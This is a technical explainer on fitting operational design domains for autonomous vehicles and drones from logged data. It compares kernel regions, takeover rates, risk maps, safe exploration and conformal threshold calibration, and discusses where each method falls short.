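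The spacing rule is the main change from the first version of January 2026, which used fixed constants for the widths. Those constants made the region grow as records accumulated, because thousands of faint tails add up. In a test on a square 10 units wide with one corner cut off, the region eventually reached 3.4 units beyond the true edge. With the new rule, that distance shrank to 0.1 units as the number of records increased.

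Christensen and colleagues also prove that with the new rule the mismatch between the computed and the true region tends to zero as records accumulate. The proof assumes that the records fall independently and evenly across the true region. Operating logs do not meet this assumption, because operators decide when and where to run. The "true region" in the theorem is the region from which the records come, and the proof does not require it to be safe.

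### The collision-avoidance test

The most realistic test uses two small programs that advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They are simpler relatives of PYCASX, the experimental program for which Werner and colleagues wrote an ODD by hand. DLR fitted a region to the states recorded in earlier experiments and compared it, at a million test points, with the known ODD for each program.

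Precision is the share of accepted points that lie inside the known ODD, and recall is the share of points inside the known ODD that the method accepts. If the known ODD contained all the safe conditions and no others, precision below 1 would mean that the method accepted some unsafe conditions (false inclusions), and recall below 1 would mean that it rejected some safe ones (false exclusions).

| | Climb or descend | Turn |
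|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision at the lowest threshold tested | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold tested | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, so fewer than 1% of the points the method accepted were outside the known ODD. Accepting every test point would have given precisions of 0.789 and 0.738. However, at the thresholds DLR calibrated using held-out records, the region left out about two fifths of the known ODD for climbing and descending and more than half of it for turning.

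Christensen and colleagues attribute the low recall to the log, which has no records from large parts of the known ODD, so no kernels lie there. Their figures support this for the climbing program. Even at the lowest threshold, $10^{-16}$, which excludes only points with practically no affinity, recall is just 0.633, and the calibrated threshold lowers it by another 0.04. Recall at the lowest threshold was still 0.633 when they used only 5,000 records drawn at random from the 622,110, so more records of the same kind would hardly help. The explanation is less complete for the turning program, where recall falls from 0.655 at the lowest threshold to 0.461 at the calibrated one because of the choice of threshold, not gaps in the log.

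The calibrated threshold should reject at most about one in ten future records that resemble the log. The recall of 0.461 is consistent with this limit because its test points are spread across the whole known ODD, including parts where the programs have never operated. An operator would see few rejections while conditions stay the same, but might see many after moving to new ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes the same gap in general terms: a model of the ODD built from data only approximates it and will leave parts inadequately covered. For a shuttle, the gap mostly means lost service. A collision-avoidance program that had to stop giving advice outside its region would leave pilots without help in encounters it was designed for, so low recall can also be a safety problem.

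Another weakness of the test is that the known ODD of each program is a box of ranges, with no relations between parameters. The climbing program's ODD, for example, allows a height difference of up to 3,000 feet, a vertical speed of up to 3,000 feet a minute and up to 40 seconds to the closest approach, in any combination. A box drawn around the log would have reproduced this ODD exactly if the records reached every limit. The test therefore shows that the kernels are cautious, but not that they can recover interactions between parameters, which is the main reason to learn a boundary.

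A smaller experiment comes closer to that. DLR cut out of the climbing program's domain every encounter in which the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach. This left a notch with valid conditions above and below it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from the notch. The kernels accepted 4.2%, and adding points known to lie outside the domain lowered this to 0.55%. That last reduction relied on knowledge that was not in the log, because somebody had to declare those encounters off limits.

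### Other one-class methods

Statisticians have fitted regions to points for decades, and several of the standard tools are simpler than DLR's. A kernel density estimate also puts a bump on each record, but adds the bumps together. A Gaussian mixture describes the records with a few large bell-shaped clouds. A one-class support vector machine fits a surface around most of the records and leaves a small fraction outside. An isolation forest cuts the space at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. Outliers usually need few cuts. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from a point to the fifth-closest record.

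Christensen and colleagues compared their method, autoSAFE, with all of these on five artificial regions, fitting each method to 1,000 records. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which equals 1 if the method ranks every point inside the region above every point outside it.

| Region | autoSAFE | Kernel density | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Isolation forest | Convex hull |
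|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut square | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Two discs | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.482 |
| Banana | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.332 |
| Five dimensions | 0.856 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture beats AutoSAFE on all five regions. DLR claims only that its method is competitive on the two-dimensional regions, and the table supports this. Some of the other scores may reflect tuning more than the methods. For instance, the support vector machine's 0.337 on the banana may be partly due to the tuning rule, which chose the settings that put the training records furthest inside the surface and so could favour a loose fit.

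The similarity to the kernel density estimate in two dimensions is not surprising. Taking logarithms of the formula for the affinity gives

$$-\ln\bigl(1 - \alpha(x)\bigr) = \sum_i -\ln\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

where the approximation holds if every $\alpha_i(x)$ is small. Away from the records, then, autoSAFE ranks conditions much as a density estimate would if it used the same bumps.

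DLR puts more weight on reproducibility. Shuffling the records changes autoSAFE's affinity by less than one part in a hundred trillion. A regulator would want that, but the benchmark measured it only for autoSAFE, and an ordinary density estimate with a fixed width doesn't depend on the order of the records either. The better arguments for autoSAFE are probably its procedure for points known to lie outside the boundary and its score with fixed limits.

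The results in five dimensions are more worrying. With a threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE wrongly accepted 86.4 percent of the test points outside the region. In higher dimensions, each point has more records at a moderate distance, and the tails of their kernels raise the affinity almost everywhere, so the useful thresholds lie very close to 1. A threshold of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. In the test of the climbing program, ordinary computer arithmetic would have rounded the affinity to exactly 1 for 26.3 percent of the test points, so DLR had to compute with logarithms to tell those points apart. DLR found that narrower kernels help in five dimensions, but left a principled way of choosing their width to future work. Its artificial tests stop at twelve dimensions, whereas Werner and colleagues needed 37 rows for the operational domain of PYCASX.

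The kernels are also aligned with the axes, so they can't tilt to follow a relation such as "more rain, less speed". DLR tested this on narrow bands at different slopes. With 1,000 records, the overlap with the true band was 0.916 when the band ran along an axis, but 0.744 at the steepest slope. The kernels also mishandle directions, treating bearings of 179 and −179 degrees as 358 degrees apart instead of 2.

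On real records, the choice of method can change the size of the fitted region several times over. When DLR fitted seven other kinds of region to the same states from the climbing program, their overlap with autoSAFE's region at its lowest threshold ranged from 0.25 to 0.79. The regions differ partly because some methods draw the boundary more strictly than others. Even so, an engineer who says only that the boundary "comes from the data" has left out the choice of method.

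### Dense is not the same as safe

The main objection to all these methods is that a region fitted to recorded conditions shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a bus crosses a badly designed junction forty times a day, the region will include that junction and exclude a quiet road that the bus could easily handle but has never used. Christensen and colleagues concede this, but reply that the region is one piece of evidence, for use alongside exclusions that experts set. This is reasonable, but it leaves most of the safety question with the experts. It also claims less than their January version, which described the affinity as "a measure of proximity to known safe conditions". That description would be accurate only if somebody had checked that each recorded condition was safe.

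With duplicates removed, the region does not show how often the drone has flown in a given condition. A wind speed at which it has flown ten thousand times and one at which it has flown once both have an affinity of 1. The software keeps the counts as background information but does not use them to set the boundary. This avoids the inflation described earlier, but it also ignores exposure, even though ten thousand uneventful flights are much better evidence of safety than one.

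Density could still be useful if systems tend to perform worse where they have little data. Schultz and colleagues tested this in materials science, where models predict properties such as the strength of a steel. They estimated the density of the training data around each new material and checked whether low density went with large errors. They counted a prediction as good if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean.

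How well a density threshold picked out good individual predictions depended on the data. On the diffusion data, 57 percent of a random forest's predictions were good, and choosing a density threshold raised this to 96 percent while keeping 89 percent of the good ones. On steel strength, the best threshold for a random forest accepted every prediction, as did the best thresholds for three of the four superconductor models. When Schultz and colleagues grouped the predictions by density and judged each group by its overall error, density separated good groups from bad ones perfectly or almost perfectly in most cases.

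The grouped result is more encouraging for setting a boundary, which deals with kinds of conditions rather than single trips. But grouping by density may make the method look a little better than it is, as its inventors acknowledge. They also tested only whether it does better than a guess at the average, which is a very lenient standard for a vehicle that should hit a cyclist less than once in millions of miles. Density might predict large typical errors without predicting rare failures.

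Researchers who build monitors for neural networks have tried to define the right target more directly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the network can change it. But a region fitted to recorded conditions stays the same after a software update, even if the update makes the system worse in the rain. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training sets often contain examples that the finished model gets wrong, so the scope need not match the training data.

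*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how an aircraft's camera image of a runway could look entirely valid for the operating environment, and the network could give a confident answer, even though the internal features it normally relies on are missing. A boundary defined by weather, altitude and runway type would not exclude that image.

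A more basic problem is that density depends on how the parameters are expressed, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a drone's flights are spread evenly over wind speeds from 1 to 10 m/s, so their density is uniform. If another engineer logs wind pressure, which grows with the square of speed, the same flights are ten times as dense at 1 m/s as at 10 m/s, and a rule that rejects sparse conditions would reject strong winds first. DLR proves that autoSAFE gives the same region when a parameter's units change, say from feet to metres, provided that the software first rescales each range. The proof does not cover squaring, and both scales are valid, so choosing the more sensible one still takes engineering knowledge.

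### What nobody has tested yet

The published tests of autoSAFE all seem to come from DLR, and they leave out changes in conditions, such as a new route or season, and mislabeled records, both of which affect most logs. If the drone crashes in a 9 m/s wind and someone files the flight with the ordinary ones, the affinity at 9 m/s rises from 0.011 to 1. Christensen and colleagues state that their results do not establish stability under either problem.

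Even correct labels can conflict, because the algorithm requires that no condition appear both among the accepted records and among the known outside points. A drone may cope with a 9 m/s wind one day and crash in it the next. Whoever prepares the data must then drop one of the two flights or add a parameter, such as gustiness, that distinguishes them.

Recent work elsewhere replaces density with another signal or uses it for another purpose. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, argues that density-based detectors memorise the tasks in the training data. Its method instead monitors the robot's internal estimate of its progress through a task. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a probabilistic description of the ODD to test AI systems, where knowing which conditions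 are common is useful in itself.

The closest alternative, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), also derives an ODD from data, but it uses the conditions in which an object detector worked reliably. It produces human-readable rules, so an engineer could question one without having to understand several hundred thousand kernels. But it requires a record of how well the detector performed in each condition, which a log of wind, rain and speed does not contain.

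## Fitting the boundary to failures and near-failures

If the log also records what went wrong, an analyst can estimate the risk of each condition and keep those where it is low enough. Unlike the regions that Christensen and colleagues fit to recorded conditions alone, this boundary could exclude a dangerous junction that a bus crosses every day, as long as the log contains some evidence of the danger.

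### What to count

A crash is the outcome everyone wants to avoid, but few systems crash often enough in any one condition for anyone to estimate a rate. Analysts therefore count more frequent events, which they expect to become more common as the risk of a crash rises. All of these outcomes have gaps:

| Outcome | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Crash | Nearly all the occasions when the system was unsafe but lucky |
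| Takeover by a person | Errors nobody noticed, and what the system would have done next |
| Hard braking | Steering errors, and cases where the system should have braked but didn't |
| Lane departure | Danger from vehicles ahead, and errors where the lane lines are too faint to measure from |

Some of these events are also good driving. A car that brakes hard for a child running into the road has done its job.

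Takeovers have attracted the most study, partly because regulators ask for reports of them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires manufacturers in its testing program to report the time, place and details of each disengagement, meaning an exit from automated mode, according to *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025). But many takeovers have nothing to do with failure. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They kept 6,206 after removing unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. An analyst who counted all 16,446 might mistake turns at junctions for system failures.

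The remaining takeovers mostly reflect a driver's judgement. In 65.6 percent of those with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, although the median gap was only 0.08 seconds. To see what prompts drivers to act, Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking and compared it with how the assisted car approached the vehicle ahead, measured as closing speed divided by distance. For each 0.01 per second by which the car's value exceeded the model's prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher. So takeovers partly measure how much the car's braking differs from a person's, which is related to danger but distinct from it.

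A simple count of takeovers also gives a nervous tap on the brake the same weight as a narrow escape. Analysts can grade takeovers by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, but they have to include the seconds after the takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

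### From counts to a boundary

The analyst first matches each takeover to the conditions at that time and place, using weather records and a map. The uneventful kilometres need the same treatment, because a count without its exposure gives no rate. If $n$ takeovers occurred over a distance $E$ in some condition, the estimated rate is $n/E$. If takeovers happen independently and at a constant rate within the condition, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and an exact 95 percent interval for the rate is

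$$\left[\frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2n}}{2E},\ \frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2n+2}}{2E}\right]$$

where $\chi^2_{q,k}$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. The analyst then excludes every condition whose upper limit is above the highest acceptable rate.

The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Takeovers | Distance (km) | Rate per 1,000 km | 95% interval |
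|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.07 |
| Light rain | 3 | 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
| Heavy rain | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |

If the operator accepts at most 0.3 takeovers per 1,000 km, dry roads and light rain stay inside the boundary and heavy rain falls outside it. The observed rate in heavy rain is fifty times the dry rate, but it rests on a single takeover. The lower end of its interval is close to the dry rate, and the upper end is more than 200 times higher. Heavy rain might be no worse than light rain. If the two had the same rate, at least one of the four wet-weather takeovers would still happen in heavy rain about 12 percent of the time. The operator is therefore excluding heavy rain mainly for lack of evidence. It would take about 17,600 more kilometres in heavy rain, without another takeover, to bring the upper limit down to 0.3.

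The interval may also be too narrow if it treats related events as independent. Three takeovers at the same flooded corner during the same storm are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

With more parameters the counts get very thin. Five parameters with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, most of which will have no takeovers and little driving. A regression gets round this by assuming that the rate changes smoothly. In a Poisson regression, for example,

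$$\ln \lambda(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the rate in condition $x$, so that each step in a parameter multiplies the rate by a constant factor. If the analyst codes dry, light rain and heavy rain as 0, 1 and 2, the invented data give a factor of about 6.6 per step. The estimate for heavy rain becomes 0.76 per 1,000 km, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 4.

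That is narrower than before, but most of the improvement is at the lower end, and only the upper end matters for exclusion. The narrowing also comes from assuming a constant factor, not from any new driving in heavy rain. If a sensor works well up to some rain intensity and then suddenly fails, the regression will smooth over the drop.

Decision trees can represent sudden changes because they split the conditions at cut-off values. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses them to refine the limits of an automated parking system from simulated runs. The trees produce rules that a person can read, so an engineer can quickly spot oddities in them. For example, two of the published rules contradict each other. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside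 the ODD, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little enough rain. Another pair of rules allows heavier rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but excludes it when the air is clearer. These oddities may come from noise in the simulated runs or from a printing error.

### Adding up risk along a road

*Identifying the Operational Design Domain for an Automated Driving System through Assessed Risk* (Lee et al., 2020) applied the idea to maps. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) describes this method as a statistical approach that finds the geographic regions where risk is acceptable. Four of the 2020 paper's five authors also wrote a patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, which sets out such a procedure in detail.

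It starts with a proposed map and a range of weather, and divides the map into road segments. For each segment in each kind of weather, it computes

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i S_i \, E_i \, P_i$$

where $i$ runs over types of object, such as trucks, pedestrians and traffic lights. $S_i$ is the loss, in money, if the system fails to react properly to the object, and $P_i$ is the probability that it fails. $E_i$ is how often the vehicle meets such an object on that segment, which is exposure as hazard analysts use the word, not distance driven. Combinations of segment and weather with too much risk drop out. A city street might stay in the ODD in light rain while a highway stays in only when it is dry.

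Suppose, using invented numbers, that failing to react to a pedestrian costs \$5 million on average and that the system fails once in 10,000 encounters. The expected loss is then \$500 per encounter. The risk per trip is \$1,000 on a street with two pedestrians per trip, and half a cent on a divided highway with one pedestrian per 100,000 trips. The same poor detector is therefore acceptable on the highway but not in town. This is sensible if the highway estimate is right, but pedestrians are so rare on highways that a survey lasting a few days would probably record none.

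This method estimates failure probability by object and weather, so truck detections from the whole map can help estimate the risk on a segment with little traffic. That is its main advantage over counting takeovers on each road, but it relies on more assumptions. One version in the patent adds up separate risks for the parts of the software that locate the vehicle, detect objects and plan its path. The patent states that failures of these parts may not be independent, and suggests a single overall measure as an alternative.

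The procedure is less convincing in how it combines segments into routes. The patent claims that any route within the resulting ODD has a risk below the threshold, but the risk of a route is the sum of the risks of its segments. If the threshold is \$1 and three consecutive segments each have a risk of 40 cents, each segment passes, but a trip over all three has a risk of \$1.20. A threshold per kilometre would avoid this problem.

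In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs*, Smart and Stetson (2021) instead proposed calculating the total by summing over the scenarios that make up an ODD.

### Where lane keeping stops working

Lane-keeping systems, which steer a car along the middle of its lane, suit this kind of study because millions of cars have them and every second of driving yields a measurement. Farah, Bhusari and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain*, had 19 people each drive a Tesla Model S for 55 km on Dutch public roads. They compared four situations. The manufacturer's manual placed a tunnel and a curve inside the ODD and a city street without edge markings outside it. The fourth situation was an off-ramp, where the system might or might not work.

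Nobody needed to crash, because the study scored risk from the car's position and movement. For each boundary of the lane, such as a painted line or a wall, the risk was

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, k M V^2 \cdot \max\left(e^{-|r|/D},\ 0.001\right)$$

Here $M$ is the car's mass, $V$ its speed towards the boundary, $r$ its distance from the boundary and $D$ one fourteenth of the lane's width. The factor $k$ describes how hard the boundary is, from 0.1 for a painted line to 0.7 for a concrete tunnel wall.

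The unmarked street had the highest average risk, followed by the tunnel, the off-ramp and the curve. Only the differences between the curve and the other three were statistically significant. The tunnel ranked surprisingly high for a situation inside the ODD, but its rank depends heavily on $k$, because a drift towards the wall counts seven times as much as the same drift towards a painted line. Farah and colleagues could not decide which situations belonged in the ODD, because they would have needed to know the maximum risk the manufacturer accepts, which manufacturers keep confidential.

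In a questionnaire, about two thirds of the drivers misjudged whether the unmarked street was inside the ODD, mostly by assuming it was. Drivers who think the system can handle a road have less reason to take over there, so a takeover log might make the riskiest of the four situations look acceptable.

Five years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, covered far more cars and roads. Their records come from *OpenLKA* (2025), an open dataset of more than 60 car models, with more than 200 hours of driving in Florida and over 80 hours contributed by drivers elsewhere. They counted a failure when the car strayed more than 0.25 m from the middle of the lane or the system disengaged. They then trained classifiers to predict failures from curvature, speed, lane markings, light, weather and road surface.

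Curvature and lane markings mattered most. The risk of straying rose markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a bend with a radius of about 167 m), and reliability declined above 60.7 miles per hour. An ODD could include these thresholds from the classifiers, but they need care for several reasons.

First, the limits apply to curvature and speed separately, but the sideways acceleration a car needs in a bend depends on both. It equals $v^2\kappa$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $\kappa$ the curvature. At the curvature limit, this is 4.4 m/s² at 60.7 miles per hour but 1.1 m/s² at 30. Wang and colleagues show that entering a bend requires the steering force to build up at a rate that grows with the cube of speed, and they suspect that limits on this force explain why cars drift outwards.

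The 0.25 m limit that defines failure is also close to the car's usual offset from the middle of the lane. For bends, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to this offset, $0.214 - 8.327\kappa$ in metres, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. Even at zero curvature, the fitted average is 0.21 m off centre, so a little more drift counts as failure. Taken literally, the line crosses the limit in a bend of about 230 m radius in one direction but only in a bend of 18 m radius in the other. A camera-based program estimated these positions, so the measurements may also be least accurate where the lane markings are faint, which is where the driving systems have most trouble.

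The sampling is the biggest obstacle to using the results as a boundary. Wang and colleagues compared the failures with a similar amount of randomly selected normal driving. This is an efficient way to learn what makes failures more likely, but it removes the information about how often they happen. Suppose the analysts had kept every failure and one in 200 stretches of normal driving. Conditions with even odds of failure in the sample would then have odds of 1 to 200 on the road. Anyone who knew the sampling fraction could make this correction and recover the failure rate, which an operator would compare with a limit.

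### When supervisors expect trouble

Supervisors may also behave differently in the conditions an analyst wants to compare. Suppose a system makes an error that needs correcting 0.05 times per 1,000 km, whether the road is wet or dry. In dry weather, its supervisors take over only when it makes such an error. In rain they expect trouble, so they also take over 0.25 times per 1,000 km when nothing is wrong. The log will show six times as many takeovers per kilometre in rain, and a boundary fitted to it may exclude rain because of the supervisors' expectations, even though the system makes no more errors there. More driving will not remove this confounding, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

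Counting crashes instead can produce the opposite error. Supervisors who take over early in rain prevent some crashes that the system would have had on its own, so rain may look safer than it is. This matters most to an operator who plans to remove the supervisors.

Experience can have a similar effect. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 people learning to drive cars remotely while a safety driver in each car could intervene. Over more than 14,000 km, interventions became significantly less frequent during a remote driver's first 400 km. Hans and Adamy interpret this as the remote drivers learning, although safety drivers might also have come to trust them more. If a company trained its remote drivers in a rainy autumn and then operated through a dry spring, some of the beginners' mistakes would look like effects of rain in its log.

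An analyst can reduce these effects by comparing wet and dry trips with the same supervisor, or by assigning supervisors to shifts at random. Wang and Zhou made this kind of comparison when they checked that approaches faster than a human driver's were associated with takeovers even within a single drive. But neither method helps if every supervisor is more nervous in the rain. In that case, it is better to replay each takeover in simulation to see whether the system would have recovered, or to use a measured outcome such as the shortest time to collision.

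Drivers also choose when to use a system. If they switch it off in the worst downpours, the kilometres logged as heavy rain will come from the milder ones. The Florida drivers in the lane-keeping study were told to use the system as much as possible, except where using it would create a hazard. That instruction helps, but the worst conditions are still likely to be missing from the data.

### No outcomes from outside the boundary

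By refitting the boundary, an analyst can remove a condition that was wrongly included, because takeovers keep occurring there, but can't restore one that was wrongly excluded, because the system no longer operates in it. The Michigan shuttle, for example, never ran in heavy rain, so it produced no data on that condition. Banks have the same problem with rejected loan applicants, since they never learn which of them would have repaid.

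These mistakes add up. Suppose an operator tries 50 conditions for 1,000 km each and permanently drops any that produces a takeover. If the true rate in every condition is an acceptable 0.1 per 1,000 km, each has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one takeover, so the operator will lose about five good conditions by chance. Requiring a low upper limit on the rate is safer but makes this problem worse, because 1,000 km without a takeover still gives an upper limit of 3.7 per 1,000 km. If the upper limit had to be below 0.3, the operator would drop all 50 conditions.

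The obvious remedy is to keep testing outside the boundary with a supervisor aboard. This gives evidence from the real system on real roads, but it costs wages and exposes other road users to some risk. The patent adds that supervisors may notice an error too late to prevent an accident, that they lose concentration over long shifts, and that their knowledge of the system goes out of date when the software changes. It also states that companies often declare the whole tested area part of the ODD regardless of how many times supervisors had to intervene. This last criticism is fair, but it concerns how companies use the trials and is not a reason to stop running them.

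Simulation avoids the danger and can produce as much heavy rain as engineers need. The patent suggests darkening recorded camera images and adding noise to lidar data to imitate different conditions. However, the resulting failure rate is only as accurate as the imitation. If engineers don't know how spray from a truck affects their lidar, they can't simulate it properly, and the simulation will still produce a precise but unreliable failure rate.

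The patent also includes shadow operation, in which a person drives while the automated system runs in the background without controlling the vehicle. Engineers can see whether the software would have detected a cyclist in heavy rain, for little more than the cost of the driver and the equipment. But they can't see the consequences of the system's decisions. A lane-keeping system that can't steer hard enough for a sharp bend may look fine because the person's steering keeps the car in the middle of the lane.

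### Extending the region step by step

A cautious operator can also extend the boundary in small steps, testing new conditions only when earlier tests indicate that they are safe. This is called safe exploration. Yanan Sui and colleagues published a well-known algorithm for it, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt needs a safety measurement $f(x)$ from every test in condition $x$, and a minimum acceptable value $h$. For the Michigan shuttle, $f$ could be the gap in metres left in front of a dummy after braking in rain, with $h$ set at 3 m.

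1. Start with a small region that engineers already know to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the test results. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate of $f$ and its uncertainty in every condition, including untested ones. Compute from it a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$.
3. Add a new condition $x'$ to the region if some condition $x$ already inside satisfies $l(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$. Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety could change between conditions.
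4. Find the conditions inside the region where a good result could extend it further, by making the same calculation with $u(x)$ in place of $l(x)$. Test the one with the greatest uncertainty.
5. Update the model and repeat until no test could extend the region.

(Sui and colleagues wanted to find the best setting for a machine, so SafeOpt also tests conditions that might perform best. Someone drawing a boundary can leave that part out.)

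Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers have tested the shuttle in rain of up to 2 mm an hour and believe the gap can shrink by at most 2 m for each extra millimetre. If the lower bound on the gap at 2 mm an hour is 7 m, which is 4 m above the 3 m minimum, the region can grow to 4 mm an hour. If a test at 4 mm an hour gives a lower bound of 5 m, the region can grow to 5 mm an hour. If a test at 5 mm an hour then gives a lower bound of 3.4 m, the region can grow by only another 0.2 mm an hour. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks.

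With high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe condition, but only if $f$ is as smooth as the model assumes and $L$ is large enough. The engineers have to choose $L$ before seeing the conditions it applies to. If water began to stand on the road when rainfall reached 4.5 mm an hour, and the gap suddenly shrank by 6 m, the test at 5 mm an hour could end with the shuttle hitting the dummy. A larger $L$ would protect against this, but it would shorten every step, so the engineers would need more tests and more rainy days.

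SafeOpt also can't jump across an unsafe region. On the drone with the resonant frame, an exploration that began at low rotor speeds would stop short of the resonance. To reach the higher speeds, someone would have to supply a second starting point already known, from other evidence, to be safe.

Finally, the method depends on learning something from every test. A single trial gives almost no information about an event that happens once in 10,000 km, so exploration has to use a near-failure measure such as the stopping gap. The engineers must then work out separately what crash rate a 3 m gap corresponds to.

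## Choosing the threshold

Every fitted boundary gives each condition a score, such as a takeover rate or the kernel affinity, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. In the SafeOpt example, the engineers simply required a stopping gap of 3 m. A more systematic choice can start from costs, held-out records or a required level of performance.

### Weighing a failure against a handover

Suppose a driverless car can stop and hand over to a remote operator. Let $p$ be the probability that the car fails if it carries on, $C_F$ the average cost of a failure and $C_H$ the cost of a handover. The car should hand over when

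$$p\,C_F > C_H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_H}{C_F}$$

C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If, for example, a failure costs \$1,000,000 and a handover costs \$50, the threshold is 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 trips.

This assumes that handing over always prevents the failure. If the operator can prevent only half of the failures, a handover saves half as much and the threshold doubles to 0.0001. So the worse the operator is at preventing failures, the more risk the car should accept before handing over. The arithmetic is right, but a company in this position should probably improve its remote operation before it changes the threshold.

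The cost of a failure is hard to estimate, since it may include deaths, lawsuits and the end of the project. If the company uses \$1,000,000 and is wrong by a factor of ten, the results are these:

| True cost of a failure | Correct threshold | Worst decision the company makes at 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| \$100,000 | 0.0005 | Pays \$50 to avoid an expected loss of \$5 |
| \$10,000,000 | 0.000005 | Accepts an expected loss of almost \$500 to save \$50 |

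Underestimating the cost wastes up to about \$450 per decision, and overestimating it wastes up to \$45. That is a reason to guess high, although the total loss also depends on how many trips fall between the wrong threshold and the right one.

The rule also needs a probability of failure, and neither the affinity nor a takeover rate is one. Even a proper estimate is hard to check when the probability is this low. To show with 95 percent confidence that a given kind of trip fails less than once in 20,000 trips, an analyst needs about 60,000 trips of that kind without a failure.

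### A budget for false exclusions

Christensen and colleagues set the threshold for their kernel regions without estimating any probability of failure. They use split-conformal calibration, which needs only records of valid conditions. The analyst sets some of these records aside, fits the region to the rest, scores the held-out records and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With $n$ held-out records and a false-exclusion budget of $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the score at position

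$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon (n+1) \rfloor$$

from the bottom. With 99 scores and a budget of 0.1, it is the tenth smallest. If a new valid case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, it falls below the threshold only by taking one of the lowest ten, so the probability is at most 0.1.

A budget of 0.001 requires at least 999 scores, because $k$ must be at least 1. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score, so one unusual record could determine it.

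The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. For any one set of 99 records, the true rate of false exclusion could easily be from 5 to 16 percent. With 9,999 records, the range shrinks to about 9.4 to 10.6 percent. In DLR's tests on artificial regions, with 250 to 2,500 calibration records and a budget of 10 percent, the observed rates were between 9.85 and 10.35 percent. These are presumably averages over the 20 repetitions, since single runs with 250 records would vary more.

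The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering past and future cases would not change their joint probability. DLR therefore removes duplicates before fitting the region but keeps them in the calibration records, so that conditions appear as often in calibration as they do in service.

Vehicle logs can violate exchangeability even if conditions never change. A car that records its state ten times a second produces long runs of nearly identical records. If the analyst splits them at random, most held-out records will score high because the records used for fitting include a close neighbour from the same trip. Records from a new trip have no such neighbours, so the system will reject them more often than the budget allows. Holding out whole trips fixes this, but it may leave the analyst with a few hundred independent cases instead of several million records.

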